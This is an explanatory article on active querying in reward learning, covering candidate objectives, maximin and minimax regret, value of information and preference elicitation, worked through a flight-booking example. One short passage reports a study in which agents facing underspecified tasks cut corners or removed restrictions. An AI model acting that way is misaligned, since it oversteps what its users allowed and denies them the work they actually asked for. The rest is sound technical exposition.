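# Active querying of humans to narrow an AI's candidate objectives

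## An AI that does not know which objective is right

Active querying is a method for finding out what a person wants from an AI system. The system starts with several possible objectives, asks the person questions, and uses the answers to rule some out. The method grew out of preference elicitation, the part of decision analysis that identifies a client's preferences through interviews. Researchers have since applied it to product recommenders, robots and assistants built on language models.

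In this literature, an objective is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome or action a number for how good it is. A policy is a rule that determines what the AI does in each situation. If the AI has the right reward function, it only needs to compute the policy that collects the most reward. Active querying is for cases where nobody has written down the right reward function.

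### How a stated objective leaves others open

Suppose an engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it only on grass and dirt, but the robot later meets lava. Any value for lava would have led to the same driving in her tests, so they could not reveal a wrong one, and a robot that maximises the function literally may drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) use this case in *Inverse Reward Design* to argue that a written reward function is only evidence about the intended one, and that its meaning depends on the setting in which the designer tested it. Every reward function that would have produced much the same behaviour in the tests is then about as likely to be the intended one as the function Alice wrote.

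*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example with flights. Alice would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid an overnight flight. She first has her shopping agent minimise price, sees it choose a 6-dollar flight with a layover, and adds a penalty for layovers. The agent now picks the 7-dollar nonstop, which is what she wants, so she stops revising the objective. The agent never made a bad overnight booking in the training batch, so she didn't think to penalise overnight flights, and on the next batch it buys a cheap one.

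More evidence of the same kind does not always help. If two reward functions lead an expert to behave identically, no number of expert demonstrations can separate them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this problem partial identifiability in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. People also teach some parts of a task more consistently than others. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a knife across a kitchen may steer well clear of the hot stove every time but keep the knife away from other people only some of the time. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that such demonstrations make some aspects of the task clear and leave others ambiguous.

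Requests in plain language have the same gaps. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with information deliberately left out, describes agents that cut corners or removed restrictions, and concludes that current agents lack robust ways to recognise when something is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) surveys such work and reports that missing details lower agents' performance, and that giving agents a way to ask questions recovers part of the loss.

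### Two flights and four candidate objectives

For example, an assistant must book one of two nonstop flights with the same baggage allowance. Flight X costs $100 and flies overnight, while flight Y costs $140 and flies by day.

Much of the work on reward learning uses linear rewards. Each course of behaviour ξ has a list of measured features φ(ξ), each feature has a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum:

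r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

For the flights, suppose the reward is 20 for making the trip, minus 0.1 per dollar of fare, minus a penalty if the flight is overnight. Candidate r1 has no overnight penalty, so X is worth 20 − 10 = 10 and Y is worth 20 − 14 = 6. Candidates r2 and r3 add penalties for layovers and for a small baggage allowance, but X and Y do not differ on either, so their values stay at 10 and 6. Candidate r4 represents a person who dislikes night flights. Its overnight penalty is 10, which lowers X to 0 and leaves Y at 6.

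| | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight X (cheap, overnight) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Flight Y (dearer, by day) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

"Worst value" is the lowest number in the row. "Largest regret" is the most that the booking can fall short of the better flight. X falls short of Y by 6 if r4 is right, and Y falls short of X by 4 if any of the others is right.

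### A bare set or a belief

The four columns r1 to r4 form a candidate set, the objectives consistent with everything the AI has been told or has observed. A belief also assigns each candidate a probability. Which flight the assistant books can depend on whether it has a belief or only the set. If all four candidates are equally likely, X has an expected value of 7.5 against 6 for Y, so an assistant that maximises expected value books X, the night flight. It would switch to Y only if r4 had a probability above 40%. With only the candidate set, the assistant can't calculate an expected value and needs a rule that works without probabilities.

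A belief takes in prior knowledge about what people tend to like and copes with answers that may be wrong, as Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) point out in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*. They count poor handling of wrong answers as the main limitation of a bare set. But a belief requires somebody to supply the probabilities. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, doubt that anyone can do this well for a wide class of users, and find upper and lower bounds on a person's values much easier to obtain. A Bayesian would have the system use its best guess, but they answer that a choice which is good on average may still be very bad for the particular user. They cite procurement clients who did not want to "leave money on the table" and asked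 for a guarantee. The set provides a guarantee in the traveller's case, because booking Y cannot lose more than 4 under any of the candidate objectives.

Maximising expected value also has a drawback when caution matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it amounts to planning with the average reward function, which ignores how much the candidates differ. Their own robot combines a belief with worst-case planning by sampling weight vectors from the belief and planning for the worst one in the sample. For language-model assistants, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a short weighted list of possible readings of the user's request. A language model writes the readings and scores each by how well it fits the conversation so far.

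### Planning for the worst candidate

Write V(π, r) for the total reward that policy π earns on average when r is the right reward function, and R for the candidate set. Maximin chooses the policy whose value under the worst candidate is highest:

maximin policy = the π that maximises [ min over r in R of V(π, r) ]

In the example it compares 0 for X with 6 for Y and books Y.

Maximin becomes more cautious as the set of candidates grows, because adding a candidate can lower an action's minimum value but never raise it. In a large set, almost any bold action is very bad under some candidate. Suppose the assistant may also book nothing, which is worth 0 under every candidate, and we add a fifth candidate, r5, for a person to whom the trip is worth only 9 instead of 20. Under r5, X is worth −1 and Y is worth −5, so maximin now books nothing, although Y is worth 6 under each of the original four.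 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot has the same problem on a larger scale. It avoids lava, but it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Their most reliable version was the more conservative of two, which let the worst candidate change from one step of the route to the next.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) deliberately adopt a comparable rule in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, a study of household side effects. Their robot has to reach a switch, and the ways there involve dirtying a carpet, moving boxes or opening doors. It leaves alone anything its user has not approved changing. This is safe, but the robot may have to take a needlessly long route, and sometimes it has no route at all.

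The assistant becomes less cautious as answers remove candidates. If the traveller confirms that the trip is worth the money, that rules out r5, and the assistant is again willing to book Y. If she then says she does not mind flying at night, that rules out r4 too, the worst value of X rises from 0 to 10, and the assistant books X. If she says she does mind, that rules out r1, r2 and r3, and Y is certainly the right booking. A question about layovers might have separated r1 from r2, but the assistant would have booked the same flight as before.

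### Regret

Maximin also has a technical weakness, which is that adding a constant to one candidate's values can change the booking. Adding 10 to both of r4's values makes X worth 10 and Y worth 16. The traveller behind r4 still prefers Y by the same margin of 6, but the worst value of X is now 10 and that of Y is still 6, so maximin books X. The zero point of a reward function is usually arbitrary, so a maximin planner needs a common reference point for all its candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and got the best results by setting the reward of the average behaviour seen in training to zero.

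Regret avoids the difficulty by measuring each policy against the best that anyone could do under the same reward function. The definitions come in three steps:

regret(π, r) = [ max over π′ of V(π′, r) ] − V(π, r)

MR(π, R) = max over r in R of regret(π, r)

MMR(R) = min over π of MR(π, R)

The last quantity is the minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve over the candidate set. For the flights it is 4, and booking Y achieves it. Adding 10 to r4's column changes nothing, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

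Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extend these definitions to decisions made over many steps. They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies, a list f of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is then r · f, and its regret is the largest r · g − r · f over all achievable lists g. They prefer regret to maximin because regret penalizes a policy under r only where some other policy would have done better under the same r. With maximin, a candidate under which every policy does badly can dominate the choice.

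The reward numbers do not have to be exact. In a worked example by Boutilier and colleagues, eight components of a customer's utility are known only as intervals, and there are five possible product configurations. Their maximum regrets are 10, 7, 18, 15 and 15. The system recommends the second, so the customer loses at most 7 compared with the best configuration.

Regret has weaknesses of its own. Adding a constant to all of an objective's values leaves regret unchanged, but rescaling them does not. Halving r4's values to 0 and 3 lowers X's largest regret to 3, below Y's 4, so the assistant books X instead of Y. The ranking of two options can also change when a third appears, as Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge. If the airline adds a flight Z worth 20 under r1, 0 under r2 and r3, and −10 under r4, Z's largest regret is 16, so the assistant doesn't book it. But adding Z raises Y's largest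 regret to 14 and X's only to 10, so the assistant switches from Y to X. Choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, can also sometimes do better than any fixed choice. Booking X with probability 0.4 and Y otherwise caps the expected regret at 2.4, but the assistant in the example has to commit to one flight, so its figure stays at 4.

Whether or not these objections hold, answers that shrink the set of candidate reward functions can never raise minimax regret, because every function left in the set was already there. Viappiani and Boutilier note this, and regret-based questioning relies on it.

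### Kinds of question

A query is a question put to a person whose answer bears on which objective is right. Four kinds recur.

A bound query asks whether the reward for some action in some state is at least a given number. Regan and Boutilier favour it because it needs only a yes or no, and either answer narrows the interval that contains the reward. In the flight example, asking "Is flight X worth at least 5 to you?" would settle the question. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so an interviewer can recast the query as a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery.

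In a comparison, the person picks one of two courses of behaviour, such as two flights, without giving any numbers. With more than two options, this becomes a choice query. If the reward is linear, the answer cuts the space of possible weights in two. For example, if the traveller prefers X to Y, then 10 minus her overnight penalty must be at least 6, which rules out every candidate with a penalty above 4. Picking the best of k options gives k − 1 such inequalities.

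The options can also be reward functions. In Mindermann and colleagues' method, the designer sees a small set of them and chooses the one that would lead to the best behaviour. In the flight example, the designer would choose between r1 and r4, and the natural way to do so is to compare the flights the AI would buy under each.

Permission queries ask whether the AI may change something. Zhang and colleagues have the robot sort the features of the house into those it may change, those it must not, and those it does not know about, and ask only about the last group. For the assistant, an equivalent question is "May the flight be overnight?"

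In an example this small, all four questions split the candidates in the same place. In larger problems, they differ in how much effort they require and how much they rule out. A question's value also depends on how the AI represents its uncertainty. If the AI assigns probabilities to the candidates, it can judge a question by how much the answer should raise the expected value of its final decision (the expected value of information) or reduce its uncertainty (information gain). If it has only a set of candidates, it can use the expected reduction in minimax regret.

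### How people answer

To learn from an answer, the AI needs a model of how answers arise. The usual one makes the chance of picking an option grow exponentially with its value:

P(person picks c from C, given r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over all options c′ in C

The rationality parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she picks at random, and when β is very large she almost never errs. Economists and psychologists use the same formula, often calling it Boltzmann rationality. For two options it is the Bradley-Terry model. When the options are reward functions, r(c) is the true value of the behaviour that reward function c would produce.

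With β = 0.5, the assistant asks the traveller to choose between X and Y. She picks X with probability 0.88 if her objective is r1, r2 or r3, and with probability 0.05 if it is r4. The assistant starts with a belief of 25% in each objective. By Bayes' rule, its belief in r4 falls to about 2% if she answers X and rises to about 73% if she answers Y. After Y, the expected value of the night flight is only 2.7, so the assistant books Y. It keeps r1, r2 and r3 as candidates because people with those objectives sometimes pick the more expensive flight.

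*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the formula to many kinds of human behaviour. A demonstration is a choice from all the things the person could have demonstrated, and switching a robot off is a choice between turning it off and letting it continue. The paper also derives the formula from a weaker assumption than near-perfect rationality, that people on average come within some margin of the best option. A wider margin means a lower β. As β grows without limit, the probabilities become hard constraints, and the chosen option must be at least as good as every other. A bare candidate set treats every answer this way.

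Merker and colleagues relax the model differently, by giving each feature its own β. A value of zero for "overnight" would describe a traveller who compared the fares but never looked at the departure times, so her choice of X would give no evidence about r4. The standard model's single β cannot express this, and the AI also needs some way to set its value. Guessing too high is worse than guessing too low, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), because the AI then treats a careless answer as strong evidence.

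## What a question is worth

The assistant may ask the traveller one question before it books flight X or flight Y. "Do you mind night flights?" bears directly on the choice. "Window or aisle?" may bear on it indirectly, even though both flights have both kinds of seat, because preferences are often correlated. Suppose that travellers with objectives r1 and r2 always take the window, and travellers with r3 and r4 always take the aisle. The seat question then splits the candidates in half, while the night question separates r4 from the other three. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume for now that everyone answers correctly.

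Which question is better depends on whether the assistant scores it by expected value of information, information gain or the reduction in minimax regret.

### Value of information in decision analysis

The idea of putting a value on an answer comes from business statistics. In the 1950s Harvard Business School's only statistician retired, and the school gave the course to Robert Schlaifer, a scholar of classical Greek. Schlaifer read the standard works on his own and decided that their approach was wrong because it separated uncertainty from the business decisions it affects. Raiffa became his mathematics tutor and then his co-author, as he recalls in *Decision Analysis* (2002). Their *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) covers the value of information together with "opportunity loss", another name for regret.

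Many of Raiffa's business students knew little mathematics, so he drew each problem as a tree with four moves. The decision maker chooses an experiment, sees its result, chooses an action, and learns the fact on which the payoff depends. For the assistant, these moves are asking a question, hearing the answer, booking a flight, and finding out how much the traveller minds the flight. The decision maker values the experiment by working back from the end of the tree, taking the best action wherever there is a choice and averaging the payoffs wherever the outcome depends on chance.

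Calculating the averages requires probabilities, and many statisticians of the time would not use probabilities based on judgment. Raiffa and Schlaifer collected such judgments from experts, many of them engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts were overconfident, and the ranges that should have contained the true figure half the time contained it only about a third of the time. An assistant whose belief comes from expert opinion may start out overconfident in the same way.

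Ronald Howard, at Stanford, published "Information Value Theory" in 1966, the same year he introduced the term "decision analysis" (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004, *Decision Analysis in Management Science*). According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Schlaifer measured the value of information by the expected gain in money, Raiffa and Schlaifer by the rise in expected utility, and Howard by the highest price one should pay for it. For someone who is risk-neutral, these measures agree. In the flight example, a point of reward is worth $10 of fare, so an answer that raises the expected reward by one point is worth up to $10.

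The definitions can rank questions differently when the client is risk-averse and the questions concern different decisions. The same paper describes two departments of a company that share a risk-averse utility function, each with a gamble it could investigate. Over a range of moderate risk aversion, investigating the first department's gamble adds more expected utility, but the company should pay more to investigate the second's. An assistant that has to divide its questions between a flight and a hotel would have the same problem.

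In all this work the unknown was a fact about the world, such as how much oil lies under a field. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied Howard's measure to the client's own preferences. It treated a person's utility function as a random quantity with a known distribution, so a question about preferences could be valued like any other experiment. A system could estimate that distribution from people it had interviewed before.

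### Expected value of information

Let b be the assistant's belief, and let EU*(b) be the expected value of the best policy under that belief:

EU*(b) = max over π of Σ b(r) · V(π, r), summing over the candidates r

For a question q, let P(a) be the probability of answer a, and let b_a be the belief after hearing it. The expected value of information is

EVOI(q, b) = Σ P(a) · EU*(b_a) − EU*(b), summing over the possible answers a

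If each candidate is 25% likely, the assistant would book X if it couldn't ask anything, for an expected value of 7.5. If it asks the night question, it has a 75% chance of hearing "no" and booking X, worth 10, and a 25% chance of hearing "yes" and booking Y, worth 6. The average is 9, so the question's EVOI is 9 − 7.5 = 1.5. If it asks the seat question, "window" leaves r1 and r2, so the assistant books X, worth 10. "Aisle" leaves r3 and r4, under which X is worth 5 on average and Y is worth 6, so it books Y. The average is 8 and the EVOI is 0.5.

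EVOI cannot be negative, because the assistant could always ignore the answer and make the same booking. It is positive only if at least one answer would lead to a better booking. It also cannot exceed the value of learning the objective outright. Here that value is 1.5, the same as the EVOI of the night question, so a follow-up about layovers or luggage would add nothing for this booking.

A question is worth less when the person sometimes answers it wrongly. The traveller's choice between X and Y would separate the same candidates as the night question, but with the rationality parameter of 0.5 used earlier, its EVOI is only about 1.07, because the assistant can't be sure which answers are wrong and sometimes acts on one.

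The assistant can also use the value of information to decide when not to ask. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* makes the general point that a system can safely ignore information about preferences if the burden of obtaining it outweighs the improvement in the decision. Measured in fares, the question about night flights is worth $15 and the question about the seat is worth $5. If the traveller would pay $10 to avoid an interruption, the assistant should ask about night flights but not about the seat.

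Chajewska and colleagues tried the method on a difficult medical choice. Pregnant women can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or no test. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the riskier one is more accurate and available earlier in the pregnancy. Clinicians commonly recommended testing for every woman over 35, although the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

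The usual way to measure such feelings is the standard gamble. An interviewer describes a health condition, then a drug that cures it with some probability and otherwise causes a painless death, and asks whether the patient would take it. The interviewer adjusts the probability until the patient's answer changes, then moves on to the next outcome. The testing model had 108 outcomes, too many for a full interview. At each step, the program of Chajewska and colleagues instead picked the outcome and probability with the highest EVOI and updated its belief. It stopped once the expected loss from acting on its current recommendation fell below a threshold.

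They tested it on the recorded utilities of 51 women, estimating the distribution from four-fifths of them and trying the program on the rest. With the looser of two thresholds, it needed between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best). However, one recommendation lost 0.28. The tighter threshold took 5.9 to 9 questions on average and cut the average loss to at most 0.015. The program's first questions tended to be easy, because they used probabilities far from the point where the woman would have been undecided. The women did not use the program themselves, so the test could not show how they would have coped with its jumps from one outcome to another.

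### Information gain

The other common measure for an assistant with a belief leaves the booking out. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss:

H(b) = − Σ b(r) · log₂ b(r), summing over the candidates r

The information gain of a question is the expected fall in entropy:

IG(q, b) = H(b) − Σ P(a) · H(b_a), summing over the possible answers a

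Four equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2 bits. Either answer to the seat question leaves two equally likely candidates, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the question gains 1 bit, the most any yes-or-no question can gain. A "yes" to the night question leaves no uncertainty, and a "no" leaves three equally likely candidates, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

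An assistant that maximises information gain therefore asks about the seat, although the answer is worth only a third as much to the booking. It may also keep asking questions whose answers can't change the booking. If the traveller says "window", a question about layovers would remove the one remaining bit of uncertainty by separating r1 from r2, but X is the right flight for both.

The measures can differ widely, as they do if the assistant asks about layovers first. A "yes" singles out r2, so the information gain is 0.81 bits, the same as for the night question. But the EVOI is zero, because the assistant books X after either answer.

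The same thing happens on a smaller scale when the candidates form a continuous range. Suppose the assistant knows only that the overnight penalty lies between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. It can ask whether the traveller would pay some extra amount to avoid flying overnight. Asking about $50, or 5 points, halves the range and gains a full bit, with an EVOI of 0.75. Asking about $40 gains only 0.97 bits but has an EVOI of 0.8. The $40 question is better because $40 is the difference between the fares, so a traveller with a penalty of exactly 4 points would be indifferent between X and Y. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, for standard gambles, the best place to split the range is always a point where two strategies tie, at least where a person's utilities for different outcomes are independent.

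Viappiani and Boutilier object to reducing uncertainty "for its own sake", and count entropy among several measures that do so. Their objection is strong when there is one decision to make and the options are known, but weaker when the assistant will serve the same traveller for years. Next month's flights may differ in their layovers, and then it will matter whether she is r1 or r2. An assistant that cannot list its future decisions cannot compute their EVOI, but it can compute information gain from its belief alone. Information gain also takes less computation, because EVOI requires finding the best policy again for every possible answer, which is slow when a policy covers many steps.

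### Worst-case regret reduction

With only a bare set of candidates, the assistant can ask how large its minimax regret would be after the least helpful answer. If R_a is the set of candidates that remain after answer a,

WR(q, R) = max over a of MMR(R_a)

worst-case regret reduction = MMR(R) − WR(q, R)

Before any question, minimax regret is 4, from booking Y. The seat question may leave r3 and r4 as the remaining candidates. Booking X could then lose 6 and booking Y could lose 4, so minimax regret is still 4 and the reduction is 0. After either answer to the night question, the assistant knows which flight is right, so its regret falls to 0 and the reduction is 4.

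| Question | Candidates it separates | Information gain (bits) | EVOI | Worst-case regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Window or aisle?" | r1, r2 from r3, r4 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| "Do you mind night flights?" | r4 from r1, r2, r3 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "Do you mind layovers?" | r2 from r1, r3, r4 | 0.81 | 0 | 4 |

Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, use this reduction to choose among standard gambles and call it the minimum improvement. The probability in a standard gamble can take any value, so they need a quick way to find the best one. Raising the probability makes a "yes" more informative and a "no" less so. The regret left after a "yes" therefore never rises, and the regret left after a "no" never falls. The worst-case regret is lowest where the two curves meet.

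The measure is stricter than EVOI. The seat question helps the average traveller, but the assistant cannot guarantee that it will help this particular traveller, because she might answer "aisle".

### Why maximin gives no worst-case reason to ask

A maximin planner may have no reason to ask anything, even though it is the most cautious kind. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian statistics, noticed the problem in 1954. *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) recounts that Savage called the minimax rule "utterly untenable for statistics" when applied to losses, because it was "ultrapessimistic". This is the same rule as maximin applied to rewards, and Savage complained that someone who follows it might ignore even extensive evidence.

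The reason takes a few lines to derive. Call the value that a maximin planner can guarantee its security level:

S(R) = max over π of [ min over r in R of V(π, r) ]

An answer can only remove candidates, so the security level cannot fall: S(R_a) ≥ S(R) for every answer a. A question has worst-case value only if the security level rises after every possible answer.

Now suppose that the planner may randomise between policies, and that the candidate set is closed, bounded and convex, which means that any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. Sets defined by upper and lower bounds on the weights of a linear reward are convex, and so are the sets that remain after comparisons. With a linear reward, the minimax theorem then allows the maximum and the minimum to change places:

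S(R) = min over r in R of [ max over π of V(π, r) ]

The expression in brackets is the best value attainable if r were known to be right. The security level is therefore the best attainable value under the least favourable objective in the set, r*, which is the objective that makes this value lowest.

Whatever answer a person with objective r* gives to the question, r* stays in the set, so the planner cannot guarantee more than the best value attainable under r*, which is S(R). The security level cannot fall either, so every question has at least one answer that leaves it unchanged. The same holds for a list of a hundred questions, because a person with objective r* could answer them all.

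In the flight example, the least favourable objective is r4, under which the best attainable value is 6. The maximin planner already guarantees 6 by booking Y. If it asks whether the traveller minds night flights and she says yes, it still guarantees 6 by booking Y. If she says no, it can guarantee 10, but the worst case is still a yes. So if the question costs the traveller even a cent, a planner that evaluates the whole plan by its worst case will not ask.

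A different pair of flights shows that both conditions of the theorem matter. A morning flight and an evening flight cost the same. The morning flight is worth 10t to the traveller and the evening flight 10 − 10t, and the planner knows only that t is between 0 and 1. The planner can guarantee an expected value of 5 by tossing a coin. Asking which flight the traveller prefers leaves the guarantee at 5, because someone with t = ½ could give either answer. If the only candidates were t = 0 and t = 1, the set of candidates would not be convex, and the same question would raise the guarantee from 5 to 10. If t could take any value between 0 and 1 but the planner could not toss coins, the question would raise the guarantee from 0 to 5. So a maximin planner sometimes has a worst-case reason to ask, but only where there are gaps between the candidates or the planner has to commit to a single option.

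Ignoring an answer can be reasonable. *When Ignorance is Bliss* considers an agent that knows how likely each state of the world is but not how an observation relates to the states. Suppose the assistant gives r4 a 25% chance and doesn't know whether people who dislike night flights prefer the window or the aisle. If it books X whatever the traveller says about seats, its expected value is 7.5 under every possible link between the two preferences. If it switches to Y on hearing "aisle", it does worse if people who dislike night flights turn out to prefer the window. Under the worst-case rule, the assistant therefore ignores the seat preference, which seems sensible. Savage's complaint, by contrast, concerns a planner that knows exactly what the answer means and still sees no reason to ask.

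### Why regret gives a reason

Regret falls to zero once the assistant knows the objective. A traveller with objective r4 can never get more than 6, which limits the security level. But if she says she minds night flights, the assistant books Y and she loses nothing compared with what was possible.

In the mathematics, the step that fails is changing the order of the maximum and the minimum. For regret the two orders give different results:

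min over π of [ max over r in R of regret(π, r) ] = MMR(R)

max over r in R of [ min over π of regret(π, r) ] = 0

In the second line, the planner chooses after learning r, so it can always choose the best policy and have zero regret. The minimax theorem does not apply because regret includes the best attainable value under r, which is not linear in r even when the reward is. The difference between the two lines equals the minimax regret, which complete information always removes. For maximin on a convex set, the corresponding difference is zero.

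Regret is also related to EVOI. If the assistant may choose at random, its minimax regret equals the value of complete information to a Bayesian with the belief that makes that information most valuable. In the earlier calculation, booking at random reduced minimax regret from 4 to 2.4. If the assistant instead believes there is a 40% chance of r4, X and Y are both worth 6, and learning the objective would raise the expected value to 8.4, which is also a gain of 2.4. Complete information is worth less under any other belief.

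Savage recommended regret for this reason, but later authors disagree about how much it helps. Parmigiani shows that whenever there are at least three possible states, a minimax planner would wrongly ignore some experiment, whether it minimizes maximum loss or maximum regret. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, replies that regret does better than this suggests. In some problems, no experiment has any value to a planner that uses losses, whereas it is always possible to devise an experiment that a regret planner would value. Sadler adds that a Bayesian also places no value on some relevant experiments. The flight example is consistent with both Parmigiani and Sadler. A regret planner ignores the seat question, which has positive EVOI, but values the night question. A Bayesian values both and ignores the one about layovers.

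Complete information always removes regret, but a single answer may not reduce it at all. Wang and Boutilier point out that a planner can reach a state where its regret is still positive, yet every available question has at least one answer that leaves the regret unchanged. A planner that asks only questions guaranteed to reduce regret stops there.

### Questions that only help together

We can produce such a state by keeping the four original candidates and replacing r5, who hardly wanted to travel, with a new r5 who doesn't mind flying at night but dislikes the distant airport that X uses. X is worth 0 to this traveller and Y is worth 6. All five candidates are equally likely. The assistant can ask about night flights, the airport, or both.

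| Questions asked | Candidates left after "no" to each | Worst-case regret | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | r1, r2, r3, r4, r5 | 4 | 0 |
| Night flights | r1, r2, r3, r5 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Airport | r1, r2, r3, r4 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Both | r1, r2, r3 | 0 | 2.4 |

If the assistant asks only about night flights and hears "no", r5 is still possible. Booking X could still lose 6, so the assistant books Y, which could lose 4. Asking only about the airport has the same result, with r4 in place of r5. Neither question reduces worst-case regret by itself, so a planner that chooses each question as if it were the last (myopic selection) asks neither, and the traveller never gets the cheap flight, which is better under three of the five candidates. If the assistant asks both questions, it always knows which flight is right.

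EVOI is positive from the start. Without asking, X and Y are both worth 6 on average. The answer to the night question is "no" with probability 80%, and X is then worth 7.5. If the answer is "yes", the assistant books Y, which is worth 6. Asking therefore gives an average of 7.2, a gain of 1.2. EVOI averages over the possibilities, so it counts an answer that improves the odds on X even if some uncertainty remains.

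Wang and Boutilier propose such a compromise. The planner uses probabilities to predict the answers and picks the question after which minimax regret is lowest on average, but it makes the final decision by minimax regret alone. In the example, average regret after either question is 3.2 (an 80% chance of 4 and a 20% chance of 0), so asking looks worthwhile. If the probabilities are wrong, the planner may ask more questions than necessary, but the guarantee on the final booking still holds. They also observe that an answer that leaves regret unchanged may still be useful later. Here, a "no" about night flights makes the airport question decisive.

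Averaging does not always solve the problem. If r4 and r5 each have a 35% chance, leaving 30% for the other three candidates together, X is worth 3 on average and the assistant would book Y. If it asks about night flights and hears "no", X rises only to about 4.6, still below Y's 6, so the assistant books Y anyway. That question therefore has an EVOI of zero, and so does the one about the airport. Asking both gives a 30% chance of switching from Y to a flight worth 4 points more, for a joint value of 1.2.

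Information need not have diminishing returns. Radner and Stiglitz described in 1984 how a small first piece may be worth nothing while a larger amount is worth a good deal. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) finds that this depends on how the amount of information is measured. Returns always diminish under one natural measure but almost never do under another, chosen adversarially. Questions come in whole units, though, and an assistant that scores them one at a time can miss a pair that is valuable together. Planning the whole sequence in advance avoids this, but Viappiani and Boutilier consider it impractical for all but trivial problems.

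## Choosing questions to reduce worst-case regret

An assistant that has a set of candidate objectives, but no probabilities for them, can start by finding the booking with the smallest worst-case regret, called the minimax regret. If that regret is low enough, the assistant makes the booking. Otherwise it asks a question, drops the candidates that the answer rules out, and repeats the process. Craig Boutilier co-wrote three papers that developed this method, first for a short list of decisions (2003), then for product catalogues with billions of entries (2006), and finally for plans of many steps (2009). Each version needed a fast way to compute minimax regret and a rule for choosing the next question.

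### A short list of decisions

Wang and Boutilier consider a system that must pick one decision from a fixed list, such as a list of medical treatments. The system has the probability of each outcome under each decision, but only upper and lower bounds on how much the person values each outcome. To find a decision's maximum regret, the system compares it with every other decision in turn. Each comparison requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the limits are all linear.

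The questions are standard gambles, and each answer raises a lower bound or reduces an upper one. The number in the question affects regret, as it did EVOI. If the overnight penalty lies between 0 and 10, a question that tests whether it exceeds 4 brings regret to zero with either answer. A "no" to the same question about 5 can leave a regret of 1, because the penalty may still lie between 4 and 5. The regret left after each answer is a piecewise linear function of the number, so the system can find the best number by checking only the points where pieces meet or cross. The computation grows linearly with the number of outcomes and quadratically with the number of decisions.

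A planner that asks only questions guaranteed to reduce regret can get stuck, as the example with the distant airport showed. Scoring a question by the plain average of the regret after "yes" and after "no" avoids that problem, but it can favor a threshold at the very end of a range. The planner would then ask whether the overnight penalty is above 10, its highest possible value. A "yes" would be very informative but can't happen, and a "no" adds nothing, so the planner asks the same question again. The probability-weighted average described earlier solves this by giving an impossible answer zero weight. In Wang and Boutilier's experiments, the weighted rule did considerably better than the other two.

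### A catalogue too large to list

The pairwise method is impractical for choices with very many options, such as rental cars. Boutilier and colleagues describe rental cars by 26 features, which combine in about 62 billion ways, and houses for sale by 20 features, which combine in about 48 million. To reduce the number of unknowns, they assume that a person's utility is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few features. One term might cover the size of the yard and whether there is a park nearby. With this assumption, the housing model has 160 unknown values instead of 48 million.

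That still leaves the search for the best option. Minimax regret can be written as a single minimisation over the option x and a number M:

make M as small as possible, subject to V(x′, r) − V(x, r) ≤ M for every option x′ and every r in R

There is one constraint for each way of regretting the choice, which is far too many to write down, but few of them matter. Constraint generation, a common technique in operations research, starts with a handful and adds others as needed. It works like a game between a planner and an imaginary adversary:

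1. The planner proposes the option with the lowest worst-case regret over the constraints listed so far.
2. The adversary searches all the objectives and alternatives for the pair that makes this proposal look worst.
3. If the adversary's figure is higher than the planner's, its pair joins the list and the planner tries again. If the figures are equal, the proposal is the answer.

In the flight example, suppose the list starts with only r1. The planner proposes X, which has no regret under r1. The adversary replies with r4, under which X scores 6 less than Y. With r1 and r4 both on the list, the worst-case regret is 6 for X and 4 for Y, so the planner proposes Y. The adversary can't find an objective under which Y's regret exceeds 4, so the game ends without adding r2 or r3 to the list.

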